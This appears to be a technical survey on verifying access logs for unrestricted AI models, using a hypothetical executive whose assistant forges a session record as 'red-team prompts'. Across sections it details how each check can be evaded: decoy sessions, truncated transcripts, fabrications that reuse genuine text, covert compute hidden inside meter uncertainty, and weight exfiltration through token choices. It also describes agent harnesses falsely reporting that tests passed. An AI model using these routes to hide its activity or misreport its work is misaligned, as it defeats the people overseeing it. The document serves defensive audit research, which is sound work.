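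So if a party can always commit a violation without changing any independent record, no one can soundly conclude from the records that it complied. The gateway helps only if the agent has no other way to send email. Likewise, if only the agent's own software records that a person approved an email, no one can soundly conclude from the records that anyone did.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. In Zhao's example, the agent also emailed a file to a press address after a user confirmed this in the agent's own chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the complete approval log contained no approval for it. This one email contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month, even if other records are missing. The fourth email in the gateway's log also has no recorded approval, but its verdict is "undecidable" because a person may have sent it from the agent's account.

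If the party under audit also invents entries, the auditor can no longer treat that party's own entry as proof that something happened. The impossibility result still holds, because a party that can invent entries can also leave them out. In the case of the press email, the gateway's record still proves the delivery, but the evidence that the agent sent the email came from the agent's own log.

An invented description can also make an independent record look innocent. The executive's entry gives the correct model and hours, so a second record could contradict it only if it included who was there or what they typed.

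### A ledger outside the agent's software

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a second record that includes the full conversation with the model. They studied coding agents, which run inside a program called a harness that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record of the session. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had no append-only log.

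Their first experiment, which Zhao cites, tested whether a hash chain would make a harness's record trustworthy. They added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding tool, and then modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model had never made. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider had written.

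Meanwhile, a separate process kept a ledger of each run. A harness has to call the model, so a proxy between them logged every request and every reply. It also has to act on the computer, so the process logged every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record:

1. It split both into units, such as a piece of text from the model, the details of one tool call, or the output of one tool.
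2. It looked for each of the ledger's units in the harness's record. A missing unit was an omission.
3. It looked for each of the record's units in the ledger. A unit with no match was a fabrication or a rewrite.
4. It ignored text that a harness may legitimately write by itself, such as an error message. These exemptions depended on where the text was in the record and not on what it said.

The comparison caught all 28 false records. The researchers then made the test harder by altering one unit in each of many genuine records. In later tests, they set the rules before they had any records.

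| Test | Falsified records caught | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses, with a different model driving the agents | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses and a third model, with the rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

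The false-alarm figure in the second row is hard to interpret because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. The last two rows do not have this problem.

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model to send just one, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 records from one model were missing at least one tool call. Each of these records looked complete. An access log built from them would have had gaps even though everyone involved was honest.

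### What readers missed

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could detect alterations without the ledger. They showed three AI models and a panel of twenty volunteers 115 altered records and the 115 originals, one at a time, and asked whether each record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
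| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five of the originals. The researchers had revised the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one, so cruder alterations would be easier to detect.

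Omissions were especially hard to spot. When asked directly about the 14 aider records that lacked a reply, Claude called 7 unfaithful and DeepSeek called 8. But Claude also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so their answers had little to do with the missing reply. They flagged the invented statement about the tests more often, Claude in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

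The models also overstated the independence of their evidence. When the researchers had them label which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, the share they labeled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check supported. This is a concern for any audit in which a model reads transcripts first and flags which ones people should trust.

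Giving the models the ledger as well barely changed how often they correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on. The researchers did not ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a model with both records might do better than the table suggests. Until somebody tests this, it is safer to have ordinary software compare the records.

### Getting around the ledger

A harness could try to put the same false entry in both records. The researchers modified one so that when a test failed, it reported a pass to the model and in its own record. The false result then entered the ledger as part of the next request to the model. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. The exit code exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the harness misreported a failed test, and it raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

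They also gave a model the comparison rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 attempts repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed, because the rule checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. The researchers changed one line of the rule after the first of two rounds, and the new version caught all 50 attempts in the second.

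A harness that could reach the model by another route would avoid the ledger, as in Zhao's proof. For the tests with three harnesses and fixed rules, the researchers therefore blocked all network access from each run except through the logging proxy. No other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

The comparison does not check the prompts in a harness's record. It also cannot check the text of a session's last tool output, because the harness never sends that back to the model. All the tasks had a seven-minute limit, and a single operator ran everything. The researchers assume that this operator is honest, since an operator who could rewrite the ledger would make it worthless. A partial remedy is to check the ledger against the model provider's own stored copies, which matched it exactly for all 708 model calls in those 84 runs.

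At an AI developer, a ledger like this would contain the executive's real prompts, and comparing it with a forged transcript of red-team dialogue would expose the forgery. If the assistant used the logged model to write the dialogue, the forged replies might match text in the ledger. But the ledger would also contain replies from the real session that are missing from the transcript, so the two records still wouldn't match.

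The ledger would not by itself test the summary or the declared purpose. Someone would still have to read the session to judge whether "red-team prompts" is a fair description, because this can't be done by matching text. A developer is its own model provider, so it has no outside copy like the one the researchers used. It would have to send the ledger to someone who does not answer to the executive, or use hardware that can prove which software wrote the ledger.

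### Receipts from the services an agent calls

When an agent searches the web, sends an email or places an order, it leaves traces at companies that the developer does not control. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that these companies sign receipts for what the agent asked them to do. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent carries a token that authorises it to act for its owner. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and its issuer signs it so that nobody can substitute a different key.
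2. The agent presents the token to a service, such as a search engine. The service checks the signature and then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of what the agent sent and received.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public Merkle log.
5. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks each receipt's signature and inclusion proof, and decrypts it.

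The agent and its operator never have the service's signing key, so they can't forge or alter a receipt. In Figuera's tests on a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond and each receipt was under half a kilobyte, so the time and storage required are unlikely to stop anyone from using the protocol.

The bigger obstacle is that participation is voluntary. Figuera puts current adoption at zero and says that services have no reason to issue receipts. A legal requirement might change that, and so might payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts. Until most services take part, an auditor can infer very little from a missing receipt.

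A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. It can re-sign an old event as if it were new. If a real action would have involved several services, an auditor can look for receipts from the others, but their absence is only a reason for suspicion. The owner can also be misled because a search of the log may not return every match, which is a common weakness of such logs. To avoid downloading the whole log, the owner could search several independent logs or get a signed statement from the log that the results are complete.

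Receipts also cannot cover work that involves no outside service, so an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent was idle or working without one. Figuera suggests that designated services could issue receipts at regular intervals, even when the agent had not called them, so that a missing receipt would be a warning sign, but has not worked out how to stop an operator from blocking the receipts.

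Most of what the executive did falls into this last gap. The model ran on the developer's own servers, and a conversation about how to pressure officials could take place entirely on them. If an agent had looked up the officials' biographies, a search company's receipt might help contradict the entry. But the receipt would contain only a hash of the query, so the auditor would need the text from another source. The auditor would also need the owner's key to decrypt the receipt, and the owner might be the executive. Figuera describes a possible extension that would let a regulator decrypt receipts too, but nobody has built it.

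### Comparing totals

Work that never leaves the company still uses processors and electricity, and somebody usually pays for them. An auditor can therefore compare the total usage in the log with a meter reading or a bill, without reading any sessions.

In *Harness or Model?*, a study of coding agents by Arjmandi (2026), an append-only ledger recorded the tokens that each run used. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them. Arjmandi then compared the cost of the recorded tokens with the money that had left two accounts.

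| Account | Cost of recorded tokens | Money that left the account | Unexplained | Runs with no usage record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $543 | $554 | 2% | 6 |
| Anthropic | $701 | $989 | 29% | 58 |

The 58 runs without records probably explain most of the gap at Anthropic, but Arjmandi could not confirm this. An auditor who suspected hidden use would have the same problem, because the bill shows that something is missing but not what it was.

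These figures have been corrected because the original ledger contained an honest mistake. Providers store text that they expect to process again, and charge less for it. One harness included these stored tokens in its input count, and the ledger software then added them again. A run with 1,000 input tokens could appear as 1,950. Together with a smaller pricing error, this raised the ledger's total for the OpenAI account to $2,189, about four times what OpenAI had charged. Such an error can hide a lot of unlogged use, because the log appears to account for more than the whole bill.

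### The smallest gap a meter can reveal

Suppose a developer's access log records sessions totaling 200 million tokens in a month. In tests, a million tokens take about 5 processor-hours, so the log accounts for 1,000 processor-hours. The meter shows 1,030 processor-hours.

The server could have spent the extra 30 hours on 6 million unlogged tokens, or the logged sessions could have taken longer than expected. The time per token depends on how long the prompts are and how many sessions a server handles at once. If it could be up to 5% higher or lower than in the tests, the logged sessions could have taken anywhere from 950 to 1,050 hours.

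An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations can object only when the meter shows more than 1,050 hours. Somebody who knows this can run the logged sessions as efficiently as possible, in 950 hours, and use the other 100 for hidden work. In general:

```
hidden hours the meter can miss = (highest rate − lowest rate) × logged tokens
```

| Uncertainty in the rate | Hidden hours the meter can miss | Hidden tokens |
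|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 100 | 21 million |
| ±1% | 20 | 4 million |
| ±0.1% | 2 | 400,000 |

If the executive's session used 50,000 tokens, it took about 15 minutes of processor time. Even with 0.1% uncertainty, the meter could miss eight sessions like it in a month.

Random variation matters less in a monthly total than in a single session. If the log covered 2,000 sessions of similar size and the rate varied independently by about 5% from one to the next, the monthly total would typically be off by only about 0.1%, because the differences would mostly cancel out. They would not cancel out if the operator could push them all in the same direction.

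Checking shorter periods helps a lot. On an evening with no entries, the servers for the unrestricted model should be almost idle, so even one session would stand out. A meter is therefore a good way to find sessions left out of the log. It would not expose the executive's entry, because that entry gives the correct model and hours and the totals would match.

The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that reports its total computing correctly but claims that 80% of it is inference (running finished models) and 20% is training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run.

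### Measuring electricity

The developer's own servers usually record processor time, so someone who controls those servers might be able to alter the figures. Researchers studying how governments could verify treaties on AI have looked for measurements that avoid this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting electricity meters on the power supply to each server and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras.

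The inspectors would then compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that honest declarations may not match what the chips did. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer describes as 10^25 operations may involve 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would need to know about the repetition to avoid mistaking it for hidden work.

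Electricity is also a loose measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy an Nvidia A100 chip uses per operation. For calculations with 16-bit numbers, the figure ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. Their limit on hidden work has the same form as the one for processor time, with an allowance for uncertainty about how much energy the idle chip uses:

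```
hidden operations ≤
  ((highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations
    + uncertainty in idle energy)
  / lowest energy per hidden operation
```

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the power meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to another 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. It is possible that no real schedule reaches this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that would hide at least 41%. With several further restrictions, including letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the limit falls to 5.9%.

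Power measurements are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one chip. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle, reading prompts or generating text, and flagged anything different. On a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among text generation, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

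This method might expose someone who fine-tuned an unrestricted model but recorded only conversations in the access log. It is unlikely to help with the executive's session, because planning a campaign of pressure and testing robustness both consist of a model reading prompts and generating text. The experiment also used only one chip and one small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector.

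The detector learns from recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making those recordings, the detector treats training as normal and raises no alarm. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one disguised training run completely, though it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. An inspector who tested it on undisguised training would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings themselves and test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

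## Can an auditor re-run the model to check a logged exchange?

An auditor can re-run the model on a logged prompt and work out, with a small error rate, whether the model produced the logged reply. But the calculation uses only the text and the settings, so it can't show who typed the prompt or whether this exchange is the one that took place at the logged time.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the serving software then draws a token at random, favouring those with high logits. Settings such as the temperature control how often it draws unlikely tokens. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same random numbers. So the prompt, the settings, the seed and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) should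 together allow only one reply, and an auditor who has all four can check whether the logged reply matches it.

### Replaying a computer's log

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies this test to ordinary software running on networks of computers with different owners. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Another computer feeds the logged inputs to a clean copy of the same program and compares the results with the logged outputs. A mismatch shows that the first computer departed from the program, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input.

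In *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010), Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues extended the method to a complete simulated computer. Their system also recorded chance events, such as the timing of interrupts, so a replay could reproduce them. They downloaded 26 cheats for the online game Counterstrike, and replay could detect every one. The game ran 13% slower, and each player's log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour.

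Both designs have trouble with false inputs. A faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a gale, and a replay that starts from the false reading will show nothing wrong. A machine can also record false information in a way that makes the replay look right. Both systems address this by attaching a signed hash of the sender's log to every message, which the recipient keeps and can later compare with the log. This works only if the recipient is honest, and in the running example the executive was the only recipient of the model's replies.

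### Why the same prompt gives different text

Exact replay usually fails for language models because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

The processors that run language models (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and they divide up the work according to how many requests they are handling. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip that adds four numbers as (a+b)+(c+d) when it has one request, but from left to right, as a+b+c+d, when it has four. Another user's request arriving at the same moment can therefore change the last digits of a request's logits. Different hardware can also change them. In the tests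 for *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU matched exactly, while an older type gave logits that differed by about one ten-millionth.

These differences rarely change a token, since the top candidate usually leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens nearly tie, rounding can decide between them, and the choice affects all the text that follows. An auditor who required a word-for-word match would therefore wrongly accuse many honest people. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, after which the two texts had almost nothing in common. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random draws switched off and produced 80 different replies.

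### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues get around this by measuring how far each logged token is from the one the auditor expected. Their method, Token-DiFR, applies to software that draws tokens by adding random noise to each logit and picking the highest total, as the widely used serving program vLLM does. It has five steps:

1. The serving software records the seed and settings along with the prompt and the reply.
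2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the logged reply into a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the logits at every position, based on the logged text before it, so one flipped token doesn't spoil the comparison for the rest.
3. The auditor regenerates the noise from the seed and computes each token's total.
4. Each logged token gets a score, which is how far its total falls below the highest one. The auditor caps very large scores so that a few odd tokens don't dominate.
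5. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which comes from the scores of runs known to be honest.

```
total = logit + temperature × noise
score = highest total − total of the logged token
```

Suppose the auditor's copy gives "tests" a total of 14.20, "checks" 14.19 and "officials" 6.20. If the log has "tests", the score is 0. If it has "checks", the score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "officials", the score is 8, and several scores that high would be hard to explain innocently. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

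The researchers tested three open-weight models with 2,000 prompts. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen tampered sample scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. They also report a stricter version that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU setups:

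| What the tamperer changed | AUC, 300 tokens | Strict AUC, 300 tokens | AUC, 10,000 tokens | Strict AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Rounded the weights to 4 bits | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Rounded the model's working memory to 8 bits | 0.9218 | 0.5866 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.5561 | 0.4977 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |

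Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, makes the model cheaper to run and slightly worse. The method detects 4-bit quantization very well within 300 tokens, but an auditor who can tolerate only a few false alarms would want closer to 1,000. The method could not detect the small temperature change in this setting, but it could within a few thousand tokens when the auditor used the same GPUs and software as the provider.

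Most of these are changes a hosting company might make to save money or by mistake. The researchers didn't run a controlled test of putting a different prompt above a real reply, the change that matters most for an access log. The closest evidence comes from their audit of five companies that publicly serve a Llama model. Two of the companies with higher scores used an older prompt format with an older system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text), and the researchers think this explains much of the difference. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which describes another way to verify a model's output, does include prompt tampering among its attacks.

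An unrelated prompt would probably fail the check because it changes the logits throughout the reply, especially at the start, where the model has little other context. A small edit would be harder to detect. If the executive asked for a plan to pressure certain officials and the log added "for a fictional exercise" to the request, many of the tokens in the reply might be the same with or without those words.

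Averaging can also hide a short forgery. Suppose somebody rewrites 20 tokens in a session of 50,000, and each rewritten token scores 5. The average rises by only 0.002, while honest averages for Qwen3-30B-A3B ranged from 0.00 to 0.02 depending on the GPU setup. An auditor should also look at short stretches of text and at the most extreme scores. Karvonen and colleagues detected a fault that affected only 1% of tokens by focusing on extreme scores, which the plain average had missed.

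Activation-DiFR, which is more sensitive than Token-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But a forger could write any text, run the model over it to compute the fingerprints, and pass the check. The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it, so Activation-DiFR is a poor substitute for Token-DiFR in an access log.

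Either method requires the weights. For an unreleased model, the auditor would have to work inside the company or rely on the company to run the trusted copy.

### Checking for stolen weights

The most developed proposal for re-running logged sessions is a defence against theft of a model's weights. An attacker who controls a company's servers could smuggle out the weights by hiding them in ordinary replies, for example by choosing between two plausible words to signal a 0 or a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate, isolated server re-run a random sample of logged exchanges and score the tokens much as Token-DiFR does.

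They then calculated how much an attacker could still hide without setting off an alarm. An attacker can signal one bit at a position where the auditor would accept either of two tokens, but nothing where the auditor would accept only one. In their experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could leak to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a server that sends out about that much text each day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives a false-positive rate below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions.

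For an access log, the 2% figure means that a forger has very little freedom to alter a genuine reply. About one token in fifty could be changed, usually to a single alternative, and that alternative may not help the forger. However, about 0.1% of honest tokens from the same model received the worst possible score, so one token with that score doesn't prove that a reply was altered.

The check takes little compute. Processing a finished text in one pass is typically three to five times faster than generating it, and the company needs to re-run only a sample of replies, as long as attackers can't predict which ones it will choose.

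Rinberg and colleagues assume a trusted append-only log that records every input, output and seed leaving the server. This assumption is reasonable for a paper about theft. But an auditor of an access log can't assume that the logged inputs and outputs are the ones that passed through the server, because checking this is part of the audit.

### Making the model repeatable

If a model gave exactly the same output every time, the auditor would need no threshold and could reject a transcript over a single wrong token. Serving software can now come close to this, but doing so makes it somewhat slower.

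The first method, which Thinking Machines Lab introduced in 2025, makes the GPU add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, offer a mode that works this way. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed batches of stored requests 24% to 36% more slowly. In another test, only one of 11 requests running together needed repeatable output, but the mode slowed them all, and total speed fell by 56%.

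Their own system, LLM-42, applies the slower procedure only where someone asks for it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, alongside other requests.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a block of fixed size, which fixes the order of the additions.
3. If the two sets of tokens match, it releases them to the user.
4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next one from the second pass, and generates the rest again.

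In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 with no guarantee of repeatable output and 415 in SGLang's repeatable mode. When every request needed repeatable output, LLM-42 regenerated at most 10.97% of tokens. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further by repeating only the steps where two tokens nearly tie, which were 18.56% of steps for one Llama model. It works only with random sampling switched off.

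CoRun instead fills each batch with dummy requests so that the GPU always processes the same number. It was 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order method. Its guarantee covers a single combination of hardware and software, so a company that used it would have to keep old GPUs and program versions for as long as it wanted its logs to be exactly checkable. Token-DiFR tolerates more variation in hardware and software.

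Repeatable modes don't always reproduce the same results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the logits from vLLM and SGLang while varying the batches, the way the software split up prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With a small Llama model, most setups matched every time. With a small Gemma model, every setup failed some comparisons, and vLLM's repeatable mode failed all 90 that varied the splitting. An auditor who relied on that mode to be repeatable would have mistaken these mismatches for forgery. The researchers' own program, also called Vosti, has a machine-checked proof of repeatability and passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's.

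Speed matters less for sessions with the unrestricted models than for a public service, because few people use those models. A developer could turn on a repeatable mode for these sessions alone, or run them one at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model handling one request at a time replays exactly with a fixed seed.

Training can also be repeatable. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes re-running fine-tuning from sealed records. All 2,100 training steps evaluated came out identical to the last bit, and the method slowed training by roughly 9% to 13%. An auditor could use something similar to check that a fine-tuned model came from the logged training and not from other training that removed its safeguards.

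### What a re-run would show about the executive's session

If the assistant keeps the model's real replies about the election officials but puts red-team prompts above them, the re-run check should fail, because the model would be unlikely to answer those prompts with that text. The check should also fail if the assistant had asked a model to write both sides of a fake red-team conversation, because those replies came from a request to write a dialogue, not from the prompts logged above them.

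The assistant can avoid both failures by running a real session. They type two hours of genuine red-team prompts into the same model, save the transcript, and log it in place of the executive's. The model generated every response from the logged prompts, so the transcript passes Token-DiFR and would also pass an exact replay. Neither check uses the date or the typist's identity, so an auditor can't use them to tell that the session wasn't the executive's. The substitution takes more effort than inventing a dialogue, and if the second session ran on the developer's servers, a meter there might show more use than the log accounts for.

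A transcript with its end cut off would also pass the check. Each token depends only on the text before it, so if the executive's session began with twenty minutes of real red-team prompts, the assistant could log those twenty minutes and drop the rest. Removing something from the middle is riskier, because the model had read the missing part before it wrote the later replies.

A developer could make substitution harder by having an independent server issue an unpredictable seed at the start of each session and record it at once. The transcript logged for the executive's session would then have to match that session's seed. A decoy from another session would fail because it was generated with a different seed, and even a small difference in seed is easy to detect within 300 tokens. To get around this, the assistant would have to run the decoy with the executive's seed, which an ordinary user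 couldn't do but someone who controls the serving software could.

False entries can also pass this check in sessions with AI agents, because much of what an agent reads comes from tools. If the log contains an invented search result and the model did respond to that text, the re-run will pass, as it did with the weather station's false reading.

The assistant could also log the real session in full and falsify only the principal's name. The re-run would pass, since the name isn't an input to the model. The auditor would know that this model wrote a plan to pressure election officials in response to these prompts, and the safety team couldn't dismiss the transcript as a fabrication. But the entry would name the safety team, and the re-run would give the auditor no reason to look for the executive.

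## Can the machine that runs the model write the entry and prove it?

A machine can write most of an entry and prove that it did so if every use of the model goes through one program whose code outsiders can identify. The program automatically records the account, the model version, the time and the transcript hash, but the user still has to supply the purpose.

### The attested gateway

Suppose the developer puts a single program, the gateway, between its staff and the unrestricted model, and closes every other route. In each session the gateway does the following:

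1. It checks the user's credential and copies the account and device into the entry. The assistant can no longer type "safety team" into the principal field, though a borrowed credential would still work.
2. It records the declared purpose before the model answers. The user can lie, but can't fit the purpose to the result afterwards.
3. It hashes the weights it has loaded. This blocks an entry that names a safer version of the model than the one that ran.
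4. It takes the next number from a counter. If the log holds sessions 4,117 and 4,119, an auditor knows to ask about 4,118.
5. It runs the model and hashes the prompts and replies that pass through it. The assistant can't log a staged red-team conversation in their place, or cut off the end of the transcript.
6. It signs the entry with a private key that exists only in its own protected memory. Someone who administers the server can't write entries in the gateway's name, whereas Horizon's support engineers could add transactions that looked like a subpostmaster's.
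7. It sends the entry to the log and holds back the output until the log returns a receipt. Anyone who blocks the entry gets no answer from the model.

The last step is inconvenient, because users normally read a reply while the model is still writing it. As a compromise, the gateway could register the prompt's hash before the model starts, stream the reply, and register the reply's hash at the end. If somebody cut the connection halfway, the log would still show that a session had begun and which prompt began it. The log's timestamps on these two entries are also better evidence of when the session took place than the gateway's own timestamps, because a machine's owner can often set its clock.

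Somebody could also use the same counter number twice by restarting the gateway from an old copy of its state or by running a second copy. If the gateway generates a new key each time it starts, the log can register that key and keep a separate count for it.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a similar system for companies that resell access to other firms' models. The gateway runs in protected memory, forwards each request to a provider, and signs a closing record with the route taken, the provider's token counts and a hash of the complete reply. In software tests with one request at a time, it added 0.442 milliseconds of latency at the 95th percentile. A prototype in Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests.

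Wang and Tian's design protects an honest client from a dishonest reseller. The reseller can suppress the closing record, but the client then knows not to rely on the reply. An executive who wanted to leave no trace would accept a reply without a record, so an access gateway has to withhold the output if the record is missing. Wang and Tian say their protocol doesn't guarantee a complete log. It also can't establish which model the provider ran, so a developer would have to run the model inside the same protected system.

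*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a machine-written record in more detail. The record holds the time, hashes of the query, response and weights, the device, how coarsely the weights were rounded, and the version of the serving software. A security chip signs each record, and a hash links it to the one before. The specification calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying", because the organisation that produces them also controls the system that could change them. But a security chip will sign whatever text it receives. *AEX* (2026), a proposed format for signed receipts from model services, has the same limit. A receipt proves that a trusted issuer signed the pairing of a request with an output, but the auditor still needs a reason to trust the software that requested the signature.

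### How attestation works

Attestation supplies that reason by letting somebody at a distance check which program a machine is running. The procedure has four steps:

1. When the machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it. The result is called a measurement, and changing one byte of the software changes it.
2. The processor holds a private key that software can't read. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key.
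3. The verifier, who might work for the log operator, sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement, and a new public key that the gateway has generated for signing entries.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with the hash of a published version of the gateway.

If everything matches, the verifier registers the gateway's key, and later signatures under that key show that the published program wrote the entries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the private key must never leave the hardware, because anyone with a copy could forge results. As long as the key stays secret, a regulator can rely on the measurements without trusting the machine's operator to report truthfully.

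Attestation can also help make the gateway the only route to the model. The developer encrypts the stored weights, and a keyholder releases the decryption key only to a machine with the right measurement. The keyholder shouldn't report to the executive. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for safety tests. A developer uploads an encrypted model to protected hardware, an auditor uploads encrypted tests, and the hardware signs a statement linking the model's hash to the score. When people later use the model, a further statement can link the model, its score, the prompt and the response.

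A matching measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is honest. The gateway's published version could contain a hidden command that skips logging. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, a draft by Google engineers, grade how much outsiders can check:

| Level | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| 1 | The program's hash in a public log, co-signed by independent witnesses |
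| 2 | A copy they can run and test |
| 3 | The complete source code |
| 4 | A build process that turns the source into the same program every time |
| 5 | A machine-checked proof about the protocol or the code |

An AI developer might reasonably keep its model-serving code secret. The developer has less reason to hide the gateway, which could be a much smaller program. But the serving code reads the prompts and produces the replies, so somebody independent has to inspect it as well.

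### Private Cloud Compute

The best-known deployed example is the service that runs Apple's larger AI models for iPhones and Macs. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote shell or debugging tools and run only code that Apple has signed. Each server attests to measurements of its software, and the user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public append-only log, so an unlisted version of the software would receive no requests.

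The log records software releases, not uses of the model. By design, a server deletes each request after answering it and has no general-purpose logging. An outsider can find out which programs were allowed to handle requests, but not who sent a request or what it contained. Even the software check may be delayed, because Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding it to the log.

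In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of NVIDIA processors, Intel processors with a protected mode called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the service uses its Blackwell chips. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Apple therefore now has records of both the permitted programs and the permitted hardware. An access log would need both, and an AI developer would have to add a record of sessions.

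The hardware is fast enough for this. Published measurements differ mainly because of how researchers configured the software and how many requests the machine handled at once:

| Protected hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% lower throughput, with less loss for larger batches and longer inputs |
| NVIDIA B200 with Intel TDX | 1–3% lower throughput when well configured, 30–40% with stock software |
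| Intel processors without a GPU | Under 10% lower throughput, up to 20% more delay |

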